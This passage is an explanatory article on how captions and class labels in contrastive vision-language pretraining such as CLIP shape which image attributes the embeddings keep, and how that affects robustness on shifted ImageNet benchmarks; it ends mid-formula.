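# How captions and labels in pretraining data affect the robustness of vision-language embeddings

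## Contrastive training and the measurement of robustness

A vision-language embedding is a vector that a neural network computes from an image or a text, in a space where matching images and texts lie close together. The best-known method for learning such a space is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. Most earlier image classifiers learned from class labels, which annotators chose from a fixed list, one per image. CLIP learns from captions, which can be any text that accompanies an image, such as a photo title, a description written for the image, or the alt text that a web page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture.

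Contrastive training moves an image's embedding towards that of its caption, so the wording of captions affects which differences between images the embedding keeps. The same photograph of a dog might carry the caption "dog", "a wet brown spaniel on a beach" or "Summer 2014", and each would move its embedding to a different place. The effects appear when a model is tested on images unlike its training data, such as a pencil sketch of a dog or a dog photographed from above in a kitchen. A robust model keeps its accuracy on such images.

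### The contrastive loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and jointly trained an image encoder and a text encoder on them. The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and the text encoder is a transformer. Both produce vectors of the same dimension, which are scaled to norm one, so the dot product of an image vector and a text vector is their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1.

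Training proceeds in batches of N image-caption pairs. The encoders process all N images and N captions, and the procedure computes the similarity of every image with every caption, producing an N × N grid. The N diagonal entries match each image with its own caption. These are positive pairs, meaning inputs that training pulls together. The other N² − N entries are mismatches. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives a grid of about a billion entries.

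A contrastive loss is a training objective that raises the similarity of positive pairs relative to mismatched pairs. For image i, CLIP's loss is

$$\ell_i^{\text{image}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where s_ij is the similarity of image i and caption j, s_ii is the similarity of image i and its own caption, τ (the temperature) is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity, and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction is a probability: the chance of choosing the right caption for image i if one picks among the N captions with weights exp(s_ij/τ). A second term does the same for caption i, with the sum running over images:

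$$\ell_i^{\text{text}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}$$

The loss for the batch is the average of the two over all pairs:

$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ell_i^{\text{image}} + \ell_i^{\text{text}}\right)$$

As an example of one row of the grid, suppose a batch holds three pairs, and the first image shows a dog running on a beach. Its similarity is 0.8 with its own caption, 0.5 with a caption about a dog asleep on a sofa, and 0.2 with a caption about a bowl of noodles. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 gives exponents of 8, 5 and 2, and the weights are about 2,981, 148 and 7. The correct caption's probability is 2,981/3,137, or about 0.95, and the loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the same similarities would give the correct caption a probability of only 0.44 and a loss of 0.83. CLIP learns the temperature along with its other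 parameters, starting from 0.07.

For a mismatched caption, the derivative of the row's loss equals that caption's probability divided by τ, which in the example is 0.47 for the sleeping dog and 0.02 for the noodles. About 95% of the push away from wrong captions therefore falls on the one most similar to the right caption. The encoders are under little pressure to learn fine distinctions when a batch's captions describe unrelated things, and under much more when two captions differ only in "running" and "asleep". The loss also treats every entry off the diagonal as a mismatch, even a caption from another pair that accurately describes the image.

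### Zero-shot classification

The trained encoders can classify images without any labelled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The text encoder embeds a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and each image is assigned to the class whose prompt embedding is closest to the image embedding. Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50.

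The wording of the prompt affects accuracy. The web captions used for training are seldom a single word, so a bare class name is an unusual input for the text encoder. It can also be ambiguous, as with "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Radford and colleagues found that putting the class name into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and that averaging the text embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

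Developers also build the encoders into other systems. Image search engines can rank pictures by their similarity to a typed query. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts. Google DeepMind built Flamingo (2022) by joining a contrastively trained image encoder to a language model, freezing both, and training only the parts that connect them. In such a design, the language model cannot recover a visual detail that the image encoder has dropped.

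### Kinds of training text

The datasets that recur in this research differ a great deal in who wrote the text and why.

| Dataset | Text that goes with each image | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | One of 1,000 class labels, such as "payphone" | 1.2 million training images |
| COCO | Descriptions that paid workers wrote of what the photo shows | About 100,000 training photos |
| Conceptual Captions | Alt text from web pages, after heavy automatic cleaning | Versions of 3 million and 12 million pairs |
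| YFCC | Titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users gave their own photos | 100 million photos and videos |
| LAION | Alt text from a broad web crawl, after lighter automatic filtering | Versions of 400 million and 2 billion pairs |

COCO captions describe what is visible in the image, but Flickr text often doesn't. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) recovered the original Flickr text for part of ImageNet, and its samples include a payphone titled "A Phone Call at Night" and a rocking chair titled "SILENT ROCKER". Radford and colleagues noted that many YFCC photos have even less useful text, such as a camera's automatic file name as the title or a description that lists exposure settings. When they kept only the photos with natural-language titles or descriptions in English, 15 million of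 the 100 million remained. Careful descriptions exist for a few hundred thousand images at most, so anyone who wants hundreds of millions of pairs has to use whatever people happened to write.

### Test images that differ from the training images

Robustness research compares accuracy on a standard test set with accuracy on a changed one. Some benchmarks apply computed distortions to existing images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes one of these, ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression to the whole ImageNet validation set at five levels of severity. Adversarial attacks also alter existing images, but they search for the small change that does most harm to a particular model. In a natural distribution shift, the images differ because of how people made or collected them, rather than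 through such editing.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes to images predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disputed this in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They trained a ResNet-50 on artificially distorted copies of its training images, and its error on artistic renditions of objects fell from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photos of the same classes barely changed. But the same kind of training helped little on storefront photographs from a different country, where error rates roughly doubled whatever the method. The two findings are compatible if training on distortions mainly teaches a model to rely less on texture, which helps with paintings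 and embroidery but helps little when the buildings themselves look different.

Researchers now usually test CLIP-like models on five natural distribution shifts. All five use ImageNet classes, so researchers can compare accuracy on them with ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of these tests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection process as closely as they could. They drew 10,000 new photos from Flickr, from a similar period, and had crowdworkers check them under the original instructions. Accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which is evidence against the idea that researchers had overfitted their models to the old test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original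 scores by keeping only the easiest candidates. How much of the drop reflects the models is still disputed, and a later reanalysis by Engstrom and colleagues put the models' share at about 3.6 points after correcting for a bias in how the new images were selected.

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 classes, including cartoons, origami, tattoos, toys and sculptures. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected most of them from Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Annotators for the original ImageNet were told to accept only photos, so a model trained only on ImageNet has seen very few such pictures. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 classes with about 50,000 sketch-like images that keep the outline but lack most colour and texture.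 ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so gains on the two sets are not independent evidence.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) uses photographs, as ImageNet does, but varies the scene. Crowdworkers photographed objects at home in one of four rooms, from one of three viewpoints and in one of 50 rotations, all assigned at random, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. The dataset has 50,000 photos in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. The objects are near the centre of the frame and mostly unobstructed, which makes the photos easier than ImageNet's in some respects, yet models trained on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy. These models had evidently relied on the usual backgrounds and poses.

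ImageNet-A consists of photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded many labelled photos for 200 classes and deleted those the model classified correctly. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photos, and 8,925 remained after this step. A second filter, meant to vary the kinds of error, left 1,452, from which they chose 80 by hand. The full dataset has 7,500 images. A different network, DenseNet-121, scored about 2% on them, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%.

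ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A remain in use; *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), for instance, describes them among its datasets. They may no longer count as shifted for a model trained on images from all over the web, because the web contains many cartoons and sketches.

### Effective robustness

Comparing two models only by their accuracy on shifted images can give the wrong answer about which is more robust. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two sets and model A's drops only 5. Model B's narrow lead comes from being a better classifier overall rather than from greater robustness.

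Comparing the size of the drops doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the drop itself tends to change with standard accuracy. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNetV2 follows a straight line across their ImageNet models:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{V2}} \approx 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}} - 20.2$$

with both accuracies in percent. An ordinary model at 60% on ImageNet should land near 46%, a drop of almost 14 points. One at 80% should land near 69%, a drop of about 11. The second model has a smaller drop without any special property.

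Taori and colleagues therefore measure each model against what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁(f) is the model's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β is a function that gives the shifted accuracy of a typical baseline model with the same standard accuracy. They fitted β to 78 models that had trained on ImageNet without any technique aimed at robustness. The fit is a straight line after a logit transformation, log(p/(1 − p)), of both accuracies, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A baseline model has an effective robustness near zero, and a positive value means accuracy that ordinary progress on ImageNet doesn't account for.

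If the shifted set in the two-model example were ImageNetV2, the line from Recht and colleagues would predict 68.6% for model A and 79.7% for model B. Model A's effective robustness would be about +6 points and model B's about −4, which reverses their ranking by raw accuracy on the shifted set.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues put the drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 at about 12 points for most ImageNet models and about 6 for the original CLIP models. A baseline model at 75% on ImageNet should therefore score about 63% on ImageNetV2. A CLIP model at 75% scores about 69%, so the CLIP model's effective robustness is around 6 points, which was large at the time. Taori and colleagues had found that, among high-accuracy models, the clearest gains on shifts of this type were about 1 to 2 points, in models trained on far more data than ImageNet. One model trained on 300 million images had slightly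 negative effective robustness.

CLIP's lead was much larger on the other sets. Radford and colleagues compared a CLIP model with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 that had equal ImageNet accuracy, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, by Fang, Wortsman and colleagues, also presents this comparison. CLIP was ahead by about 6 points on ImageNetV2, 35 on ImageNet-Sketch, 40 on ObjectNet, 51 on ImageNet-R and 74 on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A gap overstates CLIP's advantage because that set contains only images that a ResNet-50 had failed on, so the closely related ResNet-101 scores near zero by construction. For the same reason, the baseline on ImageNet-A is not a straight line. Models weaker than ResNet-50 all score near chance, and accuracy climbs steeply for stronger ones. Taori and colleagues had to fit the baseline for that set in two pieces, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues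 leave the set out of some of their plots.

A technique can raise effective robustness while lowering both standard and shifted accuracy, if standard accuracy falls further. Taori and colleagues saw something close to this in models trained against adversarial attacks. On one test with video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same networks without adversarial training. A useful technique therefore also has to raise shifted accuracy. Effective robustness also depends on the choice of baseline. The ImageNet test set resembles the training data of a classifier that learned from ImageNet, whereas a zero-shot CLIP model has not been trained on that benchmark, so the formula compares the two from different starting points.

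Effective robustness is especially useful for studying captions because researchers can use it to compare caption datasets of different sizes, provided that the baseline holds at low accuracies. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which training on a random subset of the same data lowered a model's accuracy but left its effective robustness unchanged. Comparing CLIP with ResNet-101 doesn't isolate the effect of captions, because CLIP was also trained on different images with a different loss, and used text prompts at test time. Researchers have disputed which of these differences produced its lead.

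## How captions and labels decide which image differences are ignored

If captions never mention a detail, CLIP does not directly train its image encoder to distinguish images that differ only in that detail. Class labels have a stronger effect of this kind, because a label such as "dog" gives only the image's category.

### Positive pairs as a definition of sameness

Contrastive learning also works without text. SimCLR makes randomly altered versions of each photo and trains an encoder to give versions of the same photo similar embeddings and versions of different photos different ones. The alterations include cropping, flipping, blurring, shifting the colours and converting to grey. If one version is in colour and the other is grey, the encoder can give them similar embeddings only by relying less on colour. An engineer who wants the embedding to keep colour has to leave out the alterations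 that change it.

Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, point out that CLIP and SimCLR use almost the same loss and differ mainly in that SimCLR pairs each image with an altered copy of itself, while CLIP pairs it with a caption. The way pairs are made determines which differences between images the model should learn to ignore. CLIP's training also crops images at random, which encourages some invariance to position and scale, but it doesn't change their colours. Whether the model treats red and blue objects as the same therefore depends on the captions.

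Suppose a dataset contains a photo of a red cube and a photo of a blue cube, both captioned "a cube". Let f be the image encoder and g the text encoder. Under perfect alignment, where every image has exactly the same embedding as its caption,

$$f(\text{red cube}) = g(\text{"a cube"}) = f(\text{blue cube})$$

If a photo of a red cube and a photo of a blue cube both have the caption "a cube", perfect alignment gives them the same embedding, so no classifier that uses only the embedding can tell them apart. If the captions are "a red cube" and "a blue cube", perfect alignment gives each photo the same embedding as its own caption, and the text encoder can give the two captions different embeddings.

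The loss is also lower when the encoders separate the two images. In this example, the batch contains only these two pairs, the captions name the colours, and the temperature is 0.1. If the encoders ignore colour, both captions are equally similar to each image, so the correct caption gets a probability of 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the encoders learn colour, so that each image has a similarity of 0.9 with its own caption and 0.6 with the other, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

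If images of a red cube and a blue cube are both captioned "a cube", learning to distinguish their colours doesn't lower the loss. Each image is equally similar to both copies of the caption, so the image-to-caption loss stays at 0.69 whatever the encoders learn. The caption-to-image loss is lowest, also at 0.69, when both images are equally similar to the caption. If the red cube had a similarity of 0.9 and the blue cube 0.6, this loss would average 1.55.

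In practice, training does not align images and captions perfectly, so some information about colour can remain in the image embedding even though the captions give no reason to keep it. Two image embeddings can be equally similar to a caption's embedding and still differ from each other, much as two towns can be equally far from a third.

### Captions that omit and misstate attributes

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, extended this kind of argument to images with many attributes and to captions that are sometimes wrong. They use a latent variable model, which treats the image and the caption as products of hidden variables. The hidden variables are of three kinds:

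- semantic variables **s**, which are attributes that people can describe, such as shape, size and colour
- image-specific variables **m**ₓ, such as camera noise
- text-specific variables **m**ₜ, such as tone or writing style

An image x and its caption t then arise as

$$x = g_x(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{m}_x), \qquad t = g_t(\tilde{\mathbf{s}}_{\text{sel}}, \mathbf{m}_t)$$

where s̃_sel contains only the attributes that the caption mentions, with whatever errors the caption makes about them. Both functions are smooth and invertible, so in principle one can read every attribute off the image and every stated value off the caption. The semantic variables may depend on each other in any way. Colour might depend on shape, for instance, as it does with bananas. The image-specific and text-specific variables are independent of everything else.

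In this model, captions differ from images through selection bias, which omits attributes that the image shows, and perturbation bias, which misstates them. Cai and colleagues illustrate both with an image of a large black cat and three attributes: shape, size and colour. The caption, "A cat that is red color", gives the correct shape but omits the size (selection bias) and gives the wrong colour (perturbation bias).

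Both biases are properties of a whole dataset rather than a single caption. In any one version of the model, every caption omits the same attributes. An attribute counts as perturbed if captions have any chance of misstating it, whether that chance is 1% or 90%.

### The objective and the theorem

For their proof, Cai and colleagues replace the contrastive loss with a simpler objective:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_x(x) - f_t(t)\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(f_x(x)) + H(f_t(t))\big)$$

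Here f_x and f_t are the image and text encoders. The first term is the average distance between an image's embedding and its caption's, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly the embeddings spread over the available space. Minimizing the distance term alone could give every input the same embedding, which would be useless. The entropy terms prevent this, much as the mismatched pairs do in CLIP's loss.

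The encoders output n numbers between 0 and 1, where n is the number of attributes that captions neither omit nor misstate. In this space entropy is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the embeddings are spread uniformly. The lowest possible value of L is therefore zero, which requires every image to have the same embedding as its caption and the embeddings to be spread uniformly.

By the theorem, any pair of encoders that reaches this minimum depends only on the n retained attributes. In the cat example, if two images differ only in the size of the cat, their captions contain nothing about size, so the text encoder's output cannot depend on it. Since each image must have the same embedding as its caption, the image encoder's output cannot depend on size either. The same reasoning rules out camera noise, as well as the tone of the caption, which has no counterpart in the image.

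The encoders ignore colour for a different reason. An image of a black cat might be paired with "a black cat" in one example and "a red cat" in another. The image's single embedding must equal the embeddings of both captions, so the text encoder has to treat "black" and "red" alike, and the image encoder has to ignore the cat's colour.

The embeddings have to retain shape, because otherwise they would bunch together instead of filling the space. There is always a solution that keeps the retained attributes. With one numerical retained attribute, the encoders could output its percentile rank in the training data. These ranks are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and would be identical for an image and an accurate caption. With several retained attributes, the encoders can output the rank of each one among cases that share the values of the earlier ones.

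Cai and colleagues weakened one part of the theorem in a 2026 revision. In the earlier version, the embedding uniquely determined the retained attributes. The revision guarantees only local recovery, meaning that a small change in the retained attributes almost always changes the embedding, but two very different combinations of attributes may share an embedding. In their counterexample, the encoder treats one of two retained attributes as an angle and winds it several times around a circle. Values a full turn apart then get the same embedding, even though the objective is at its minimum. The correction does not affect the result that the embedding excludes omitted and misstated attributes.

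### Controlled experiments

Cai and colleagues tested the prediction with the kind of loss used in practice, on data in which they knew every attribute and controlled every caption. Their simplest test used no pictures. They drew ten semantic variables at random, added five image-specific and five text-specific ones, and passed them through randomly initialised invertible networks to produce artificial "images" and "captions". They trained two encoders with a contrastive loss for about 100,000 steps, then trained a small network to predict each original variable from the embeddings. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

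When the ten variables were independent, R² was close to 1 for variables that the captions included and close to 0 for those they omitted. In one test, the captions omitted two variables and misstated two others. R² from the image embeddings was at least 0.96 for the six variables that the captions stated correctly and at most 0.01 for the other four. When the variables were correlated instead, R² was still about 0.99 for the six but rose to between 0.57 and 0.68 for the other four.

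Cai and colleagues then used MPI3D-Complex, a set of 460,800 small photographs of four real objects: a coffee cup, a tennis ball, a croissant and a beer cup. The photographs cover every combination of seven factors, so the factors are independent. The team wrote captions from templates that included some or all of colour, shape, size, camera height and background colour, but never the object's position. In one series of runs, they added attributes to the captions one by one. In another, they included all five attributes but replaced some of the values with random ones 90% of the time. Attributes were generally easy to predict from the image embeddings if the captions gave them correctly, but not if they were omitted or randomised. The theorem assumes continuous attributes, so this result extends the pattern to attributes with a few distinct values, which are closer to how words work.

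Their last controlled dataset, Causal3DIdent, consists of rendered scenes in which a spotlight shines on an object such as a teapot, a hare or a dragon. Some attributes in these scenes depend on others. When the captions named only the object's shape, only shape was predictable from the image embeddings. When the captions also gave its horizontal position, its colour became partly predictable, although no caption mentioned colour. This is because the formula that generates the scenes sets the object's hue to one sixth of the sum of its horizontal and vertical position codes, plus a random part. Horizontal position alone therefore explains 40% of the variance in hue, and both positions together explain 80%.

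The captions described the spotlight's position, a continuous quantity, with only five phrases such as "northwest", but predictions of the position still scored a relatively high R². Five equal intervals capture 96% of the variance of a uniformly distributed quantity, so coarse words can preserve most of the information about a continuous attribute.

### How far the theorem reaches

The results on correlated attributes show that an ignored attribute can still be predictable from the embedding. By the theorem, an omitted attribute has no influence on the embedding beyond that of the retained ones. If captions name fruit but never colour, a banana's embedding is the same whether the banana is yellow or green. Guessing "yellow" from that embedding would still usually be right, because most bananas are yellow. A test that measures only how well a classifier predicts colour across typical images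 could therefore suggest that the embedding contains colour, while comparing a yellow banana with a green one would show that it doesn't.

The theorem also concerns the substitute objective, and Cai and colleagues state that the contrastive loss may have a different minimum. Even with very large batches, the contrastive loss measures crowding among embeddings only at the distance scale set by the temperature, whereas entropy is sensitive to crowding at every scale.

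The difference matters most for attributes that captions usually get right. If the colour words in the two-cube example are swapped in 5% of batches, encoders that keep colour still have a much lower contrastive loss, although by the theorem colour should disappear from the embedding because captions sometimes misstate it. Encoders that ignore colour have a loss of 0.69, while those that give the caption with the matching colour a probability of 0.95 have an average loss of about 0.20, including the batches in which they are wrong. Keeping an attribute also lowers the loss when only some captions mention it, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

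Cai and colleagues' experiments are weak evidence about datasets with occasional caption errors, because they tested only frequent ones. In the MPI3D-Complex runs, a caption with a randomised shape named the correct one of four shapes 32.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. In the Causal3DIdent runs, they replaced every misstated attribute with a random value in every caption. The experiments are good evidence about attributes on which captions carry almost no information.

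An earlier theorem helps explain the intermediate case. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) divided the hidden variables into content, which the image and text always share; style, which sometimes changes between them; and variables specific to one or the other. They proved that encoders of the right size isolate the content when trained with the objective that Cai and colleagues later adopted. Their model allows content to influence style but not the reverse, and requires anything the text never mentions to be independent of everything else. Cai and colleagues dropped both restrictions, which brings the model closer to real photographs, where unmentioned backgrounds often go with particular objects. Daunhawer and colleagues' proof uses the same strategy as the original version of Cai and colleagues' theorem, so the counterexample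 about unique recovery affects their result as well.

Daunhawer and colleagues tested their theorem on rendered scenes with captions that always gave the object's shape and position correctly. The captions also named its colour, but with words from one of three palettes chosen at random, so the same hue could have different names. This made colour a style variable that the captions gave information about but did not determine. When the embedding had just enough dimensions for the content, it encoded shape and position. With more dimensions it also encoded colour, partly because position influenced colour in these scenes and partly because the embedding had spare capacity. Embeddings of every size mostly left out rotation, background colour and spotlight position, which the captions never mentioned. Daunhawer and colleagues concluded that, without a limit on capacity, contrastive learning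 can encode any factor that images and texts share, even if they share it only imperfectly.

CLIP embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so they probably retain some information about attributes that images and captions share imperfectly. Extra dimensions seem to matter much less for attributes that captions omit entirely. Cai and colleagues trained five-dimensional embeddings on simulated captions that contained only three variables. R² for the omitted variables was at most 0.04 when the variables were independent, but reached 0.43 when they were correlated. On MPI3D-Complex, with captions that named only colour, they varied the embedding from one to four dimensions. The omitted factors stayed hard to predict at every size, while colour needed at least two dimensions for near-perfect prediction.

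More training data does not help with such attributes if the new captions are written the same way. The minimum of the objective depends on how images and captions are paired, not on the number of pairs, so adding a billion captions that never mention texture does not change it. Extra data can bring a model closer to that minimum, and a larger sample will contain more of the rare captions that mention an unusual attribute. But these mentions can be very rare. Cai and colleagues found that terms for photographic effects such as sepia each appear in about 0.01% of LAION captions on average.

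### When an omission helps and when it harms

Whether ignoring an attribute makes an embedding worse depends on the task. Suppose a model learns from photos of dogs whose captions never mention coat colour, and its embeddings ignore coat colour as a result. This helps it recognise dogs in unusual colours, or in prints that distort colour, because a change in colour doesn't move the image away from the prompt "a dog". But the same embeddings are useless for finding a missing brown dog among black ones.

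Cai and colleagues show in a corollary that omissions and errors in captions can improve robustness. If the captions omit or misstate exactly the semantic attributes whose distribution changes between training and testing, the optimal encoders depend only on the attributes whose distribution stays the same. The same theorem implies that these omissions and errors can also hurt, because predictions for a task that needs an excluded attribute can rely only on its correlations with the attributes that remain. For the encoders to keep every attribute, the captions must mention all of them correctly.

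Their simulation shows both effects. They trained small networks on the image embeddings to predict four quantities, which depended respectively on the first three, five, seven and nine of the ten semantic variables. On test data like the training data, predictions improved as the captions covered more variables. They also trained classifiers on a task that depended only on the first five variables, then tested them after distorting the ninth and tenth with skewed and extreme values. Accuracy on the distorted data was better when the captions had omitted or misstated suitable variables. A classifier with access to all ten could pick up accidental patterns in the last two that no longer held when the values changed.

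This suggests that one could choose which attributes a model ignores by deleting the words for them from captions. Cai and colleagues present this controlled omission as a possible rather than established approach to robustness, and it faces at least two difficulties.

The theorem describes encoders on the kinds of images that occur in training. Captions can make a model ignore only the differences that those images contain. If every training photo shows a dog in full colour with visible fur, captions that omit colour and fur don't train the encoders to separate dogs by those attributes. But the theorem doesn't determine what the encoders do with a pencil sketch, which lies outside the range of the training images.

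The other difficulty is the assumption that an encoder can read every attribute exactly from the image. A real encoder has to infer from pixels that an animal is a cow, and the animal may be small, blurred or half hidden. If most cows in the training data stand on grass, grass is evidence of a cow, and an encoder can lower its loss by using it even though no caption mentions grass. Leaving an attribute out of the captions removes the direct reason to encode it, but the attribute can still help the encoder infer something that the captions do mention.

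### Class labels as the coarsest captions

In this model, a class label is a caption with an extreme selection bias. The label "dog" omits breed, size, colour, pose and background, and every image in the class gets the same text. Perfect alignment would therefore give all dog images the same embedding. Images from different subclasses, such as breeds, would become indistinguishable, which researchers call class collapse.

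Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied collapse in supervised contrastive learning, which uses images and labels but no text encoder. Its positive pairs are any two images with the same label. They analysed a simplified image, a vector

$$x = y\,\phi_1 v_1 + (y_{\text{sub}}\,\phi_2 + \mu)\,v_2 + \rho_k\,\phi_k v_k + \xi$$

in which each v is a separate direction, or feature, each φ is the strength of that feature, μ shifts the average of the subclass feature, and ξ is noise. In their illustration, y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, y_sub is +1 for a fluffy animal and −1 for one that isn't fluffy, and ρ_k gives the background, such as grass or forest. The labels contain only y. The encoder is linear, meaning that it multiplies x by a matrix of weights and adds a constant.

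Xue and colleagues proved that every encoder that minimises the supervised loss gives all training images of a class the same embedding. This collapse does not necessarily extend to new images. When the vectors have many more dimensions than there are training images, an encoder can respond to fluffiness and use the particular noise in each training image to cancel that response. A new image has different noise, so the cancellation fails, and fluffy and non-fluffy dogs get different embeddings.

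Such an encoder needs large weights because it amplifies small random fluctuations. Xue and colleagues showed that, of the encoders that minimise the loss, the one with the smallest weights does not respond to fluffiness when μ is zero and barely responds otherwise. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends towards simple solutions. They conjecture that this tendency causes collapse in practice, but they did not prove that gradient descent reaches the encoder with the smallest weights.

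Their experiments with neural networks fit the conjecture. The 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image dataset form 20 broader groups of five. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on these images using only the group labels, then tested how well a linear classifier could identify all 100 classes from the embeddings. Accuracy rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the training data), with some classes reaching around 80%, and then fell. Accuracy on the 20 groups never dropped. The network had learned differences between classes in the same group, which the group labels didn't distinguish, and later lost them.

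In their comparison of losses on the same dataset, supervised contrastive training gave 26% accuracy on the 100 classes. An embedding that contained only the group would allow at most 20%, the accuracy of guessing among the five classes in the correct group. The collapse was therefore nearly complete, though some finer information survived. The length of training can therefore affect how much unlabelled detail an embedding keeps, a factor that the theory of optimal encoders leaves out.

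Label granularity, meaning the number and fineness of the labels, determines which image differences the encoder may ignore. If the labels in Xue and colleagues' example were "fluffy dog", "non-fluffy dog", "fluffy cat" and "non-fluffy cat", fluffiness would be part of the class, and the loss would reward the encoder for keeping it. The labels would still leave out the background. Finer labels thus preserve more, but only the differences that separate the classes. Even a long list of dog breeds leaves out pose and lighting, whereas captions can mention the pose of one dog and the breed of another.

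Finer labels may help even when the final task is coarse. An encoder trained only to distinguish dogs from cats can rely on whichever cue is easiest, perhaps the shape of the muzzle, which leaves it with little useful information when a dog faces away from the camera. Distinguishing breeds requires cues from the coat, ears and tail, and some of these remain visible when the muzzle is hidden. However, finer labels have fewer examples each, so the encoder has less evidence about which features images with the same label share.

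With the finest possible labels, every image is its own class. The only positive pairs are then altered copies of the same image, as in SimCLR, so the alterations alone define what counts as the same. Class collapse cannot occur, but Xue and colleagues describe another failure, feature suppression, in which features that easily tell images apart crowd out those that indicate the class. In their linear model, an embedding with too few dimensions for all the features keeps those that vary most across images, even if they are unrelated to the class.

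To produce both failures at once, one experiment added a random bit to each CIFAR-100 image as a feature that is easy to learn but meaningless. It then compared training on pairs from the same class, training on pairs from the same image, and training on a weighted sum of the two losses.

| Positive pairs | Accuracy on subclasses | Accuracy on classes |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | 28.1% | 61.1% |
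| Same image | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| Both, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 | 35.7% | 63.9% |

Labels helped the encoder find the features that indicate the class, and image pairs helped it keep differences within the class. The combined loss did better than either alone on both measures. On CIFAR-100 without the random bit, it raised subclass accuracy from 26% to 41%. So an embedding trained on coarse labels can keep information that the labels don't contain, provided training adds another source of positive pairs.

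## How detailed captions reduce reliance on spurious features

If most photos of cows in a dataset show them on grass, a model can learn to recognise cows partly by the grass. The cow's appearance is a core feature, meaning it indicates the class in the real world as well as in the training data. Grass is a spurious feature, because it appears with cows in the training data but does not indicate a cow in general. A model that relies on grass will make mistakes on photos of cows on a beach.

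In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) developed a theory of why CLIP relies less on spurious features than a classifier trained on class labels does. In their theory, this advantage is largest when captions describe how individual cows look and what else is in the picture, and it shrinks or disappears when captions give only the class.

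### Similarity as a weighted sum of features

The theory describes each scene by a list of numbers, its features. One might measure how much the animal looks like a cow, and another how grassy the ground is. An image is a linear transformation of these numbers plus noise. So is a caption, except that it may leave some of the information out. Both encoders are linear as well, with weight matrices W_I for images and W_T for text, and training minimises a simplified contrastive loss over n pairs:

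$$L = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ii} + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert W_I^\top W_T\rVert_F^2$$

The first term is the average similarity of mismatched pairs, and the second subtracts the average similarity of matched pairs. The last term keeps the weights from growing without limit, and ρ sets its strength. CLIP's loss emphasizes the mismatched captions most similar to the right one, whereas this loss treats all mismatches equally.

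The simplified loss has a known solution. After training, an image with features u and a text with features v have a similarity of approximately

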